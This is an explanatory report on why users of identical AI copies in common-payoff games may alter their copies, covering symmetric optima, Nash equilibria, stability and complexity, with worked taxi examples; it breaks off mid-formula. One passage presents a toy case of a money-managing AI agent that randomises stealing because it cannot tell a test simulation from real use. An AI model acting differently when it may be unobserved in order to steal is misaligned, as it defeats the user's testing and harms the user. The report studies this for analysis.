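# Why users of identical AI systems may change their own copies even when everyone wants the same outcome

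## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of robots, self-driving cars and software agents often train a single policy, a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does, and install it in many machines. Each installed instance is a copy, and its user can often change it. Trouble is easier to foresee when users have rival aims than when they all want the same outcome and the developer has already optimised the policy for it. This report asks whether a user in the second case still has reason to change a copy, and what happens when several users do. These are questions about common-payoff games, in which each outcome gives all players the same payoff. Economists also call them team games or common-interest games.

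A company might train one driving policy for a fleet of taxis, sell the cars to separate owners and pay each owner an equal share of the fleet's takings. Fleets with a shared policy already exist. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots, of which those on the same task use one policy that improves with the whole fleet's experience, although individual robots may run different versions during learning. If each machine had its own owner, the owner could retrain it. Google DeepMind (2025) offered developers a robot model that they could adapt to new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations, and its successor, described in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), is available to a select group of trusted testers. The owner could also re-prompt the machine, since the policy in the 96-robot fleet takes a written instruction as part of its input. Or the owner could change a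 setting. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of a car manual, lists five speed profiles, from "Sloth", which stays under the speed limit, to "Mad Max", which drives fastest and changes lanes often. Some people rewrite the code. In *Safety*, a page of rules for the driver-assistance software openpilot, comma.ai tells anyone who makes an altered version not to weaken driver monitoring, and threatens to ban offenders and their users from its servers.

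A taxi owner whose income depends only on the fleet's takings seems to have no reason to change their own copy. A change that hurts the fleet hurts the owner, and the company would want to make any change that helps. Groves (1973) reasoned similarly about firms in *Incentives in Teams*, writing that the standard team problem has "no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest" and that employees who receive a fixed salary plus a positive share of the organisation's payoff will behave as a team. But he assumes that a best joint strategy exists and that each employee's part in it is their only best choice when the others do theirs. His conclusion therefore applies to a team that is already doing the best it jointly can, and a fleet of identical copies may be well short of that.

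So users still have reasons to change their copies. The copies might do better in different roles, which one policy for all can rule out. *CocoRNA* (2026), a system in which several learning agents design RNA molecules together, illustrates the problem. Agents with different sub-tasks have less room to adapt to their own part of the job when they must share one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Users may also judge the same change differently. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry on teams, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and common beliefs, but taxi owners who share the takings may still hold different beliefs. Users' payoffs may also differ slightly, as when an owner cares about the fleet's income and also, a little, about wear on one particular car.

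Finally, the installed policy may not be optimal even among policies that all copies share. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two search methods on several kinds of small game with two to five players. A single run found the best known shared strategy up to 93% of the time in the small random games, but as little as 24% of the time in some others. Taking the best of ten runs raised the rate to at least 87%. Checking is much harder with a large neural network, and its developer may not be able to tell how close the trained policy is to any kind of optimum.

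### Two taxis and one payoff table

We can make these reasons precise by treating each user as a player and the policy in that user's copy as the player's strategy. A user who doesn't change their copy has chosen the installed policy. This works for long tasks as well as single decisions, because a strategy can be a plan for every situation that might come up.

Emmons and colleagues use two self-driving taxis called Auto and Mobile. One group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. Each taxi can serve either group, and if both go to the same place, the other group gets no ride. The payoffs are:

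| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Auto drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

One number per cell is enough because both owners receive the same payoff. Formally, a game has a "common payoff" if *u*ᵢ(*a*) = *u*ⱼ(*a*) for every combination of actions *a* and every pair of players *i* and *j*.

A deterministic strategy always chooses the same action, while a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy profile lists the strategy of every player. Let Auto drive home with probability *p* and Mobile with probability *q*, each drawing separately. They go to different places with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and every such outcome adds 1 to the basic payoff of 1, so the expected payoff is

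*U*(*p*, *q*) = 1 + *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

It matters that the copies draw separately, because a signal both could see, such as a number that sends one home and the other to work, would be a coordination device. The table does not include one.

A player's best response is the strategy that gives the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Mobile always drives home (*q* = 1), the payoff is 2 − *p*, so Auto's best response is never to drive home. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Auto at work and Mobile at home is a Nash equilibrium, since either owner who switched would cut the payoff from 2 to 1. If both taxis drive home, either owner could raise the payoff from 1 to 2 by switching, so that profile is not an equilibrium.

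Such a switch is a unilateral change, in which one user changes a copy and all other copies stay the same. In a joint change, two or more users make changes at once, possibly in different directions. If both taxis are driving home, a switch by one owner gains 1, but a switch by both owners gains nothing because the two taxis then arrive together at the workplace. Team theorists usually call a profile that no unilateral change improves "person-by-person optimal". Yüksel and Saldi point out that when a team's expected cost is convex in its policies (roughly, bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region), finding such a profile may be enough to find the best one overall. The taxi payoff lacks the corresponding shape, so the fleet may not be doing as well as it could even when no owner can improve the outcome alone.

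Unmodified copies restrict the profiles further. The two taxis are interchangeable because swapping their strategies leaves the payoff unchanged: *U*(*p*, *q*) = *U*(*q*, *p*). In a game with more players, two are interchangeable if the players can be rearranged so that one takes the other's place and the game stays the same. A symmetric profile is a strategy profile in which interchangeable players all follow the same strategy, which for the taxis means *p* = *q*. Whether players are interchangeable depends on the game as well as on the machines. In a version of the example where Auto has a permit only for the workplace and Mobile only for the residential area, the owners are not interchangeable, so a symmetric profile no longer requires *p* = *q*.

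The payoff for a symmetric profile of the original game is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is 1 when both taxis always do the same thing and peaks at 1.5 when *p* = 1/2. Two taxis that each toss a fair coin are therefore at the symmetric optimum, the symmetric profile that no identical change to all interchangeable copies can improve. This optimum is global because no identical change of any size improves it. A profile is a local symmetric optimum if no small identical change improves it, where a small change moves the probability of each action by at most some positive amount ε.

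With different payoffs, a local optimum can be much worse than the global one. Suppose each group is so large that it needs both taxis, the trip home is worth 1, the trip to work is worth 2, and a split is worth nothing. Both copies always driving home is a local optimum, because if both become slightly more likely to drive to work, they will split much more often than they will both go there. Both always driving to work would be worth twice as much, but a training method that improves a policy by small steps can stop at always driving home.

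In the original game, the coin toss earns 1.5 on average, while two taxis with fixed, separate jobs earn 2. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) calls a team "symmetrically optimal" if, for any combination of policies its members might follow, some policy shared by all of them does at least as well. The taxis are not symmetrically optimal, because their best shared policy earns 0.5 less than separate jobs. An owner who knows this has a reason to want a change but controls only one taxi. Emmons and colleagues proved that no unilateral change improves on a symmetric optimum, though joint changes sometimes can.

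### Why copies share a policy

Shared policies can have these large drawbacks, but developers use them partly because writing, testing and updating one program is cheaper than doing so for thousands. A company that ships thousands of identical machines therefore ships them with the same source code.

Training gives another reason to use identical agents. *Parameter sharing*, in which all agents use one set of neural network parameters, is a common technique in cooperative multi-agent learning, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple case in which every agent's experience goes into one store, and each update to the single network draws on samples from the whole population. The network therefore learns from far more data than any one agent could collect. Sharing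 parameters also leaves fewer possibilities to search. If each of 96 robots has two possible actions, there are 2⁹⁶ deterministic profiles, but only two are symmetric, meaning that every robot takes the same action.

Copies that share a policy can still act differently when their inputs differ, as *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) explains. For instance, one agent may see another heading for a goal and pick a different one. The copies in the taxi table observe nothing, so only coin flips can make them act differently. Developers can also make the inputs differ on purpose. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) trains one network for a group of simulated vehicles and feeds each vehicle its own index number, so that the network can give them different actions. Sharing might still lower performance,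 according to the paper, though its simulations showed no loss. Once a fixed index assigns the jobs, the vehicles share software but no longer follow the same strategy in the sense defined above.

A developer may also have to write the policy before anyone knows which role a copy will have. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi considered how people would choose a society's rules without knowing what place they would occupy in it, a situation known as the *veil of ignorance*. Emmons and colleagues apply the idea to machines. Someone who programs household robots, for example, must specify what a robot does in each situation without knowing which robot will face it. If every copy is equally likely to end up in any given role, the choice of plans is a fully symmetric game, even when the machines differ and their surroundings are asymmetric.

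In the example, two robots reach a resource that only one can use. Each robot privately knows whether its own need is high (worth 6 to the team) or low (worth 4), which are equally likely, and acts either cautiously or aggressively. If only one robot is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are cautious, chance decides which one gets it, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared plan is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when need is high. Two robots with the same plan may still act differently because their needs may differ.

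### Where the question comes from

The study of teams in this sense began with Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Marschak wanted a scientific theory of organisations and started with the team as a particularly simple form. Radner, who developed the theory with him, places it between the theory of one person deciding under uncertainty and the theory of games. In their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, they noted that a profile with the highest possible common payoff must be a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by changing strategy alone would raise everyone's payoff above the maximum.

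That result suits an organiser who can find the best profile and give each member a separate part in it. A developer who installs one policy everywhere cannot assign separate parts, and in any sizeable game cannot expect to find the best profile, because the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues studied this restricted problem in a 2021 workshop paper, *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games*, using the example of two children who must divide the laundry and the washing-up. The 2022 version uses taxis instead. At the start of its fifth section, Emmons and colleagues remark that users of symmetrically optimal machine-learning systems might want to modify them "even for purposes of a common payoff". The remark motivates a theorem, and the paper proposes no mechanism for preventing or coordinating the changes.

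Direct field evidence is scarce. Tesla's settings and comma.ai's rules show that users can alter their copies and that at least one developer worries about it, but they are weak evidence of why users do so. A driver who selects Tesla's "Mad Max" setting, for example, presumably wants to arrive sooner. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that other AI systems retrain and fine-tune in response to a newly deployed one, so its performance comes to depend on what all of them do. But this is a position paper, and its main examples, such as pricing algorithms and rival booking agents, involve parties with competing interests. For users who want the same thing, the question is still mainly one for game theory, and most of the evidence consists of proofs and simulations.

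## Two taxis running the same software: what one user can gain alone

The best policy that Auto and Mobile can share is a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Suppose the company installs the coin in both taxis and only Auto's owner makes a change. Collecting the terms of the payoff formula that contain *p*, the probability that Auto drives home, shows what the owner can achieve:

*U*(*p*, *q*) = (1 + *q*) + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

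As long as Mobile tosses a fair coin, *q* is 1/2, so the bracket after *p* is zero and the payoff is 1.5 whatever *p* is. Auto's owner could make Auto always drive home, always drive to work, or favour one of the two, and the fleet's average takings would stay the same, because Mobile goes to the other place half the time wherever Auto goes.

The owner cannot lose either, so the fleet's takings give no reason to keep the coin. An owner who likes the car to end the day near home could make it always drive there, at no cost to anyone. (Mobile's owner would then gain by always driving to work, but by that point two users have made changes.)

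This indifference arises when a copy at an equilibrium chooses between two actions at random. Both must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise its owner would gain by making it always choose the better one. But switching to an action that the policy avoids can lower the payoff. Under the best shared plan for the two household robots that compete for one resource, a robot randomises only when its need is high, and the team's expected payoff is then 5.5 whichever action it takes. When its need is low, making it aggressive would lower the team's expected payoff from about 4.58 to 3.67.

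### Every local symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium

Emmons and colleagues proved that the same holds in any common-payoff game with finitely many players and actions. In these games, every local symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium. A developer only has to ensure that no small change, made identically to every copy of the policy, would improve the shared payoff. Then no owner can gain by changing their own copy alone, even by replacing the whole policy.

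The developer can pick any set of *symmetries* (rearrangements of the players that leave the game the same), and two players must share a strategy only if one of those rearrangements puts one in the other's place. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two next to it. The team scores 2 for each group of guests that can reach both food and drink, 1 for each group that can reach only drink, and 0 for each group that cannot reach drink.

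Rotating the square changes nothing, so the developer may require all four butlers to share a policy. Under the best such policy, each butler holds drink with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and the team earns about 1.66 per group. The developer may instead use only the half-turn, so that only butlers at opposite corners must share a policy. One pair can then always hold food and the other always hold drink, which earns the full 2 per group. The theorem applies to both arrangements, so no owner can gain by changing one butler alone in either case.

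This makes it harder for a developer to improve the fleet further. A common way to improve a group of learning agents is to retrain one while the rest stay fixed, then move on to the next. From a local symmetric optimum, retraining the first copy cannot raise the payoff, so at least two copies have to change. In their conference slides, Emmons and colleagues wrote that "No individual can innovate from a symmetric local optimum".

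The result also holds when fleets compete. If two taxi companies each install a policy that is a local symmetric optimum given what the rival fleet does, no single owner in either company can raise that company's takings by changing only their own copy.

### How the proof works

The proof assumes that one owner could gain, and shows that the shared policy was then not a local optimum. Suppose Auto's owner could raise the common payoff by switching strategies. A mixed strategy earns an average of what its actions earn, so at least one of those actions must also bring a gain by itself. Call that action *a* and the gain *g*.

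We can set aside Auto's owner and make the same slight change to all *n* copies that are interchangeable with Auto, including Auto itself. Each copy independently takes action *a* with a tiny probability *t* and otherwise follows the installed policy. The new profile is still symmetric, and we can bring it as close to the old one as we like by making *t* small enough.

Most of the time no copy switches to *a* and nothing changes. Exactly one copy switches with probability *nt*(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻¹, and because the copies are interchangeable, the switch is worth *g* whichever copy makes it. Two or more copies switch with probability at most *n*(*n* − 1)*t*²/2, and the result might be terrible. But halving *t* roughly halves the chance of a single switch and roughly quarters the chance of several. If *t* is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple ones. The small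 identical change therefore raises the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the shared policy was a local optimum.

The size of *t* matters more when a bad outcome is severe. Suppose two taxis at the workplace block the road, so that the payoff there is −100 instead of 1, and both copies always drive home. One owner could raise the payoff by 1 by switching to work. If both copies instead drive to work with probability *t* = 0.05, the expected payoff falls by about 0.16, because the loss when both go outweighs the gain when only one does. At *t* = 0.01, it rises by about 0.01. The same argument applies to larger fleets, but *t* has to be smaller. If 96 interchangeable robots each switch with probability 1 in 10,000, exactly one switching is about 210 times as likely as two or more switching.

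This result depends on the owners sharing a common payoff as much as on the copies being interchangeable. If switching one copy helped its owner at the others' expense, *g* would be that owner's gain only, and switching every copy could make everyone worse off, however small *t* was.

### An older result about juries

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, proved part of the theorem, the case of global symmetric optima, more than twenty years earlier. He studied elections in which voters want the same outcome but have different information, as jurors do. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which the group decides better, on average, than any one member would. It assumes that people vote "sincerely", each following their own information, but a voter who thinks strategically might not. McLennan showed that the best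 available strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium and does at least as well as sincere voting. When the voters are interchangeable, the equilibrium can also be symmetric.

Emmons and colleagues need only a local optimum. This matters a lot in practice, because finding the global symmetric optimum is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and training by small steps can guarantee only a local one at best. They do not cite McLennan, and the closest earlier work they found was Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 study of a single decision-maker with a poor memory.

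The global result does have an extra advantage when owners think alike. Auto's owner might believe that Mobile's owner will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise leave Mobile alone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) proves that in such a two-player game, Auto's owner has nothing to gain from changing a global symmetric optimum at any *b* from 0 to 1. Changing both copies identically cannot help because the shared policy is already the best one, and changing only one cannot help because the policy is a Nash equilibrium. The owner's expected payoff is a weighted average of these two cases, so it cannot improve either.

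An optimum that is only local gives less protection. In the earlier game, where each trip needs both taxis and the trip to work is worth twice as much, the taxis can be stuck at the local optimum of always driving home. But an owner who thinks the other owner is more than 50% likely to copy a switch to work can expect to gain by switching.

### A Nash equilibrium can be the worst shared policy

Emmons and colleagues show that the theorem's converse is false, using a version of the game in which both groups are large enough to need both taxis. Sending both taxis to the same group is worth 1, and splitting them is worth nothing. The expected payoff is now 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*pq*. If Mobile tosses a fair coin, the fleet earns 0.5 on average whatever Auto does, so it is again a Nash equilibrium for both taxis to toss fair coins.

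But they are also the worst policy the taxis could share. The taxis earn 0.52 if both drive home with probability 0.6, and 1 if both always drive home. The company could double the fleet's earnings with one update to all copies, but neither owner could gain by changing the software in one car. An owner who tries many changes and finds no improvement has therefore learned little about how good the shared policy is.

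### When payoffs or policies are slightly off

Real fleets will rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so Emmons and colleagues also worked out what happens when fleets nearly meet them. A profile is an *ε-equilibrium* if no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

Suppose first that each owner's payoff in every outcome is within ε of the common payoff. A local symmetric optimum of the common-payoff game is then a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that no owner can gain more than 2ε by changing policy alone. The factor of 2 arises because an owner's private payoff may be up to ε below the common payoff for the installed action and up to ε above it for the alternative. If Auto's owner gets an extra 0.05 whenever Auto drives home and loses 0.05 whenever it drives to work, the owner gets 1.55 if Auto always drives home and 1.5 if it flips the coin. The gain of 0.05 is half the maximum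 of 0.1 that the bound allows. The bound assumes that everyone else keeps the installed policy, and small differences can matter more when all the owners react to one another.

The installed policy may also be slightly off. Emmons and colleagues measure this by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Here each distribution covers the combined actions of the whole fleet. If the installed profile is within distance δ of a local symmetric optimum, it is an ε-equilibrium with

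ε = 4δ · max|*u*|,

where max|*u*| is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring signs. Replacing the optimum with the installed profile can change an expected payoff by at most 2δ · max|*u*|. That error can enter twice, once in the payoff from leaving the copy alone and once in the payoff from changing it. If the developer knows the Kullback–Leibler divergence ν instead, which is another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the bound becomes 2√(2ν) · max|*u*|.

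These bounds can be loose. If both taxis drive home with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, δ is 0.11 and the bound is 0.88, but the most one owner can gain is 0.12. Part of the looseness comes from where the payoff scale starts. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff changes nobody's incentives, but it lowers max|*u*| from 2 to 0.5 and the bound from 0.88 to 0.22.

In large fleets the bound can become useless. Suppose the optimum is for all 96 robots always to take the same action, and each installed copy independently takes a different one 1% of the time. At least one robot will then deviate 62% of the time, so δ is 0.62 and the bound is about 2.5 times max|*u*|. No two payoffs can differ by more than twice max|*u*|, so the bound rules nothing out.

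### When training stops short of an optimum

A developer is more likely to know what a fleet earns than how far its policy is from the optimum, and earnings can be a poor guide to what an owner could gain. Suppose both taxis have a home probability of 1/2 + *d* after training, where *d* is positive. The fleet then earns 1.5 − 2*d*², which for small *d* is only slightly less than the best shared policy earns. But an owner who makes one taxi always drive to work raises the payoff to 1.5 + *d*, a gain of *d* + 2*d*².

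When *d* is 0.1, the shared policy is 0.02 below the optimum, but one owner can gain 0.12, six times the shortfall. When *d* is 0.01, the possible gain is about 50 times the shortfall. A developer might reasonably stop training because the remaining improvement looks negligible, but leave owners with a noticeable reason to change their copies.

The developer can also use the proof to improve the whole fleet when an owner finds such a change. If a unilateral change raises the common payoff, some small identical change to all interchangeable copies must raise it too. For example, each taxi could follow the owner's version with probability 1/6 and the old policy the rest of the time. Its probability of choosing home would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the fleet would reach the symmetric optimum. The developer should not install the owner's version in every taxi, since two taxis that always drive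 to work earn only 1.

### Policies that cannot make the small change

The proof requires a policy that can move a little probability to any single action. Many policies cannot do this, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge. Robots often choose continuous quantities, such as speed or steering angle, by drawing from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose centre depends on what the robot observes. Training can move the centre or change the width, but it cannot add a 1% chance of one distant value without changing the rest of the curve.

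Suppose two taxis choose where to wait on a street with a taxi rank near each end. A taxi finds fewer passengers the further it is from the nearest rank. Two taxis earn a combined 1 at the same rank and 2 at different ranks. If the shared policy is a narrow bell curve around the left-hand rank, moving its centre slightly in either direction lowers the combined takings, so the policy is a local optimum among narrow bell curves. But one owner could nearly double the combined takings by centring their own taxi's curve on the right-hand rank. Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, notes more generally that a strategy profile can be stable against nearby changes without being an equilibrium.

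Neural networks that output a probability for each action in a list come closer to what the proof requires. But adjusting one probability in one situation may unavoidably change what the network does in others.

### Copies with incomplete memories

In a long task, a player using a mixed strategy chooses a complete plan at random at the start and follows it to the end, while a player using a *behavioural strategy* chooses an action at random at each decision, as most trained policies do. The two kinds of strategy produce the same range of results if the player remembers everything it has observed and done, but they can differ if it forgets some of this, which is called *imperfect recall*. Emmons and colleagues leave behavioural strategies to future work.

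The problem can arise with a single taxi. Suppose it loads either a child seat or a wheelchair ramp, and later drives to a school or a hospital with no record of what it loaded. Taking the seat to the school earns 1, taking the ramp to the hospital earns 2, and a mismatch earns nothing. The installed policy is to load the seat and drive to the school. Slightly changing the probability of either decision mostly adds mismatches, so the policy is a local optimum among behavioural strategies. The owner can still gain 1 by changing both decisions in that one copy. The policy would not be a local optimum among mixed strategies, because a developer could raise the payoff by shifting a little probability to the whole plan of loading the ramp and then driving to the hospital.

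*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a game with this structure to show that a strategy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one even when each of its decisions is best given the others. According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), under imperfect recall some games have no Nash equilibrium, and finding the best strategy is hard even for a single player.

A better memory does not fully solve the problem if training makes only small changes at each decision. The taxi might remember that it has loaded the ramp and still drive to the school, because that is its current policy. Loading the ramp slightly more often would then lower the payoff unless the second decision also changed a great deal. Training can reduce this risk by having the taxi try unlikely actions often enough to learn what should follow them.

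Forgetful agents and identical copies are closely related. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* with an AI agent that manages a user's money. The user first runs the agent in a simulation and gives it control of the real money only if it does not steal there. The agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation. Its payoff is 1 for investing the real money, 3 for stealing it and 0 if the user catches it stealing in the simulation. If it steals with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)² + 3*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 9/8 at *p* = 1/4.

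We can also treat the two runs as two copies on a team. Chance decides which copy runs in the simulation, and neither copy knows whether it is the one. Stealing with probability 1/4 is then the symmetric optimum. As the theorem implies, changing only one copy's probability doesn't raise the expected payoff, which here stays at exactly 9/8.

### How hard it is to find a symmetric equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues also studied how hard it is to compute a Nash equilibrium in which interchangeable players share a strategy. They proved the problem is *CLS-complete* for common-payoff games. CLS, short for "continuous local search", is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a search that keeps moving uphill on a smooth, bounded landscape must eventually approach a point where it can climb no further. "Complete" means the problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any other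 problem in it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them.

Training by gradient descent is a search of this kind, except that it reduces a measure of error instead of raising a payoff. Symmetric equilibria are exactly the *stationary points* of the payoff from a shared policy, where the landscape does not slope upwards in any direction open to the search. Two fair coins are a stationary point both in the original taxi game, at the top of a hill, and in the game where each trip needs both taxis, at the bottom of a valley. A method that finds some symmetric equilibrium therefore won't necessarily find a good one. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that, short of a major breakthrough in complexity theory, no method is fundamentally faster than gradient descent on every game of this type.

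Their proof of hardness uses games with five players. At about the same time, Ghosh and Hollender proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) that two players are enough. Nobody has proved that CLS-complete problems can't be solved quickly, but a fast method for them would contradict assumptions that cryptographers use.

These games are hard because the players must share a strategy. Without that requirement, anyone who has the full payoff table can pick the largest entry, which is always a Nash equilibrium. Large systems rarely come with a full table, though, and then even the unrestricted problem can be hard. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that finding even one Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete in networks where each player has two actions and each pair of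 neighbours shares a payoff. Adding an opponent can also make the unrestricted problem hard. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an equilibrium between a team of two and a single adversary is also CLS-complete.

All of these results concern the hardest games in each class, and the difficulty also depends on how much precision the developer wants. Ghosh and Hollender point out that gradient descent finds a rough equilibrium in their two-player games in a reasonable time, and that the problem becomes hard only when the permitted error is exponentially small. A developer who wants to keep an owner's possible gain below a thousandth of the payoff range does not have to solve the hard version.

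A large number of copies need not be an obstacle either. Tewolde and colleagues give a method whose running time stays manageable relative to the size of the payoff table when the symmetries leave only a few distinct kinds of action. If all the taxis in a fleet are interchangeable and each can only drive home or to work, a shared policy is a single number, the probability of driving home, however many taxis there are. In a long task, though, every complete plan counts as a separate action, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations a taxi might meet.

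## The same two taxis when both users make changes

Once both owners make changes, the result depends on how the changes fit together. Suppose both taxis start with the fair coin. Auto's owner raises the probability of driving home by *a* and Mobile's owner raises it by *b*, where a negative number means driving to work more often. Substituting *p* = 1/2 + *a* and *q* = 1/2 + *b* into the payoff formula gives

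*U* = 1.5 − 2*ab*.

A change by one owner alone still has no effect on the payoff, and the same change to both copies still lowers it by 2*a*². But if the owners move by the same amount in opposite directions, the payoff rises by 2*a*². The coin toss is a *saddle point*, like a mountain pass where the ground falls in one direction and rises in another.

### Whether the owners can see each other's changes

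Suppose Auto's owner makes the taxi always drive home. The fleet still earns 1.5, since Mobile is still tossing its coin. Mobile's owner then sees what Auto does and makes Mobile always drive to work. Now *a* is 1/2 and *b* is −1/2, so the payoff rises to 2, the highest in the table. The first change didn't raise the payoff by itself, but it made Auto predictable, so Mobile's owner could respond to it.

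If neither owner can see what the other is doing, both might set their taxis to always go to the same destination. Each has correctly worked out that this change doesn't reduce the fleet's earnings as long as the other taxi keeps flipping its coin. But if both taxis always drive home, the fleet earns only 1.

Owners who picked a fixed destination at random would match half the time, so their expected payoff would still be 1.5. But fixed destinations that match will keep matching until someone notices, whereas two coins give the taxis a new chance to differ every day. Owners are also unlikely to pick at random. If each has an 80% chance of choosing home, perhaps because most owners like to have the car nearby in the evening, the expected payoff falls to 1.32. Owners who have similar tastes or have read the same advice will tend to make the same change, which is harmful in this game.

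Noticing the problem may not solve it either. If both owners switch their taxis to the workplace on the same evening, the taxis will be together there the next morning.

The process can also start by accident. Suppose a routine retraining leaves Auto driving home 51% of the time. This alone doesn't change the expected payoff, but Mobile would now earn 1.51 by always driving to work, which is strictly better than flipping the coin. If Mobile's owner makes that change, Auto's owner can raise the payoff to 2, the best possible outcome, by always driving home. But if both copies drift to 51%, both owners have a reason to choose work, and the fleet earns 1 if they act at the same time.

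### Copies that keep learning separately

Learning algorithms can have the same problem with no owner involved. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each draw a number from a bell curve, and their shared reward is the product of the two numbers. The curves are centred on −0.25 and 0.25, and each update can move a centre by at most 1. With the other agent fixed, the first agent gains by moving up and the second by moving down. If both move at once, the centres become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from about −0.06 to −0.56. If the first agent moves and the second then responds, the centres become 0.75 and 1.25, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

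Small steps are safer. Suppose each taxi continually adjusts its own probability by following the payoff's slope upward. The slope is −2*b* for Auto and −2*a* for Mobile, so the sum *a* + *b* shrinks while the difference *a* − *b* grows. Even a tiny initial difference will widen until one taxi always drives home and the other always drives to work. Only copies with exactly the same probability would return to the coin flip.

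*Best-response dynamics*, in which players keep shifting towards their current best responses, behave similarly. According to *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017), they lead to a deterministic equilibrium in almost every common-payoff game, from almost every starting point. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) studied games in which players' payoffs can differ. They proved that when players learn independently and each pursues its own payoff, a mixed equilibrium can be robustly stable only if no nearby joint change would benefit everyone. (The result sets aside any part of a player's payoff that the player's own choices cannot affect.) The two coins fail this test because a small move in opposite directions benefits both taxi owners, so it is good for them that independent learners tend to leave the coin toss.

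Learners that change their behavior in large steps may never settle on different actions. In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, each player keeps a tally of the other's past actions and chooses the best response to that tally. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) notes that players who all use this rule often fail to coordinate, particularly in games that reward them for acting differently from each other.

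In the taxi example, each taxi goes to whichever place the other has visited less often. If both tallies start slightly tilted towards work, both taxis drive home on the first day. That tips both tallies towards home, so both drive to work on the second day, and so on. After a year, each tally shows the other taxi dividing its time equally, as it would if it chose by tossing a fair coin. But the taxis have gone to the same place every day, and the fleet has earned 1 a day instead of 1.5.

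Copies that share one policy throughout training cannot become different in this way. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) tested several methods on the taxi game with payoffs of 1 and 0. Ordinary shared policies succeeded about half the time, while copies that could compare random numbers always succeeded.

### Which shared policies withstand small joint changes

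Emmons and colleagues call a profile locally optimal among "possibly-asymmetric" profiles if no small change improves it, even when the players can change their policies in different ways. They proved that in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a local symmetric optimum meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic.

If every copy always takes the same action, then, no group of owners can raise the payoff by small changes. If the copies randomise, some group can, however small its members keep their changes. Emmons and colleagues call a randomising policy like this unstable. For owners who share a payoff, instability means that some combination of small changes would help them all, but they may miss it and make a combination that does harm.

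The theorem excludes *degenerate* games, in which certain payoffs are tied. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two players could each switch actions alone without changing the payoff. A mixed equilibrium is degenerate if the payoff is the same whatever actions the players draw from their mixes. A game is degenerate if it has a degenerate equilibrium, although the proof only needs the equilibrium in question to be non-degenerate.

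The two coins are not degenerate, because Auto's choice affects what it earns. When Mobile's coin sends Mobile home, Auto earns 1 by driving home and 2 by driving to work. But suppose each taxi also picks at random between two empty, equally fast roads. The choice of road affects nothing, so no joint change to it can help, even though the policy is mixed.

### Why a deterministic policy is stable, and when ties spoil it

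Suppose all copies always take the same action, and then each starts to depart from it with a small probability. Since the installed policy is a Nash equilibrium, a departure by one copy alone never helps. Without degeneracy, it strictly hurts, whichever copy departs, with perhaps one exception. A departure by several copies at once might help a great deal, but it is much rarer.

With two copies, let the departure probabilities be *t*₁ and *t*₂. Suppose the first copy can depart alone at no cost, the second loses *L* by departing alone, and both gain *G* if they depart together. The payoff then changes by

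*t*₂[*t*₁*G* − (1 − *t*₁)*L*],

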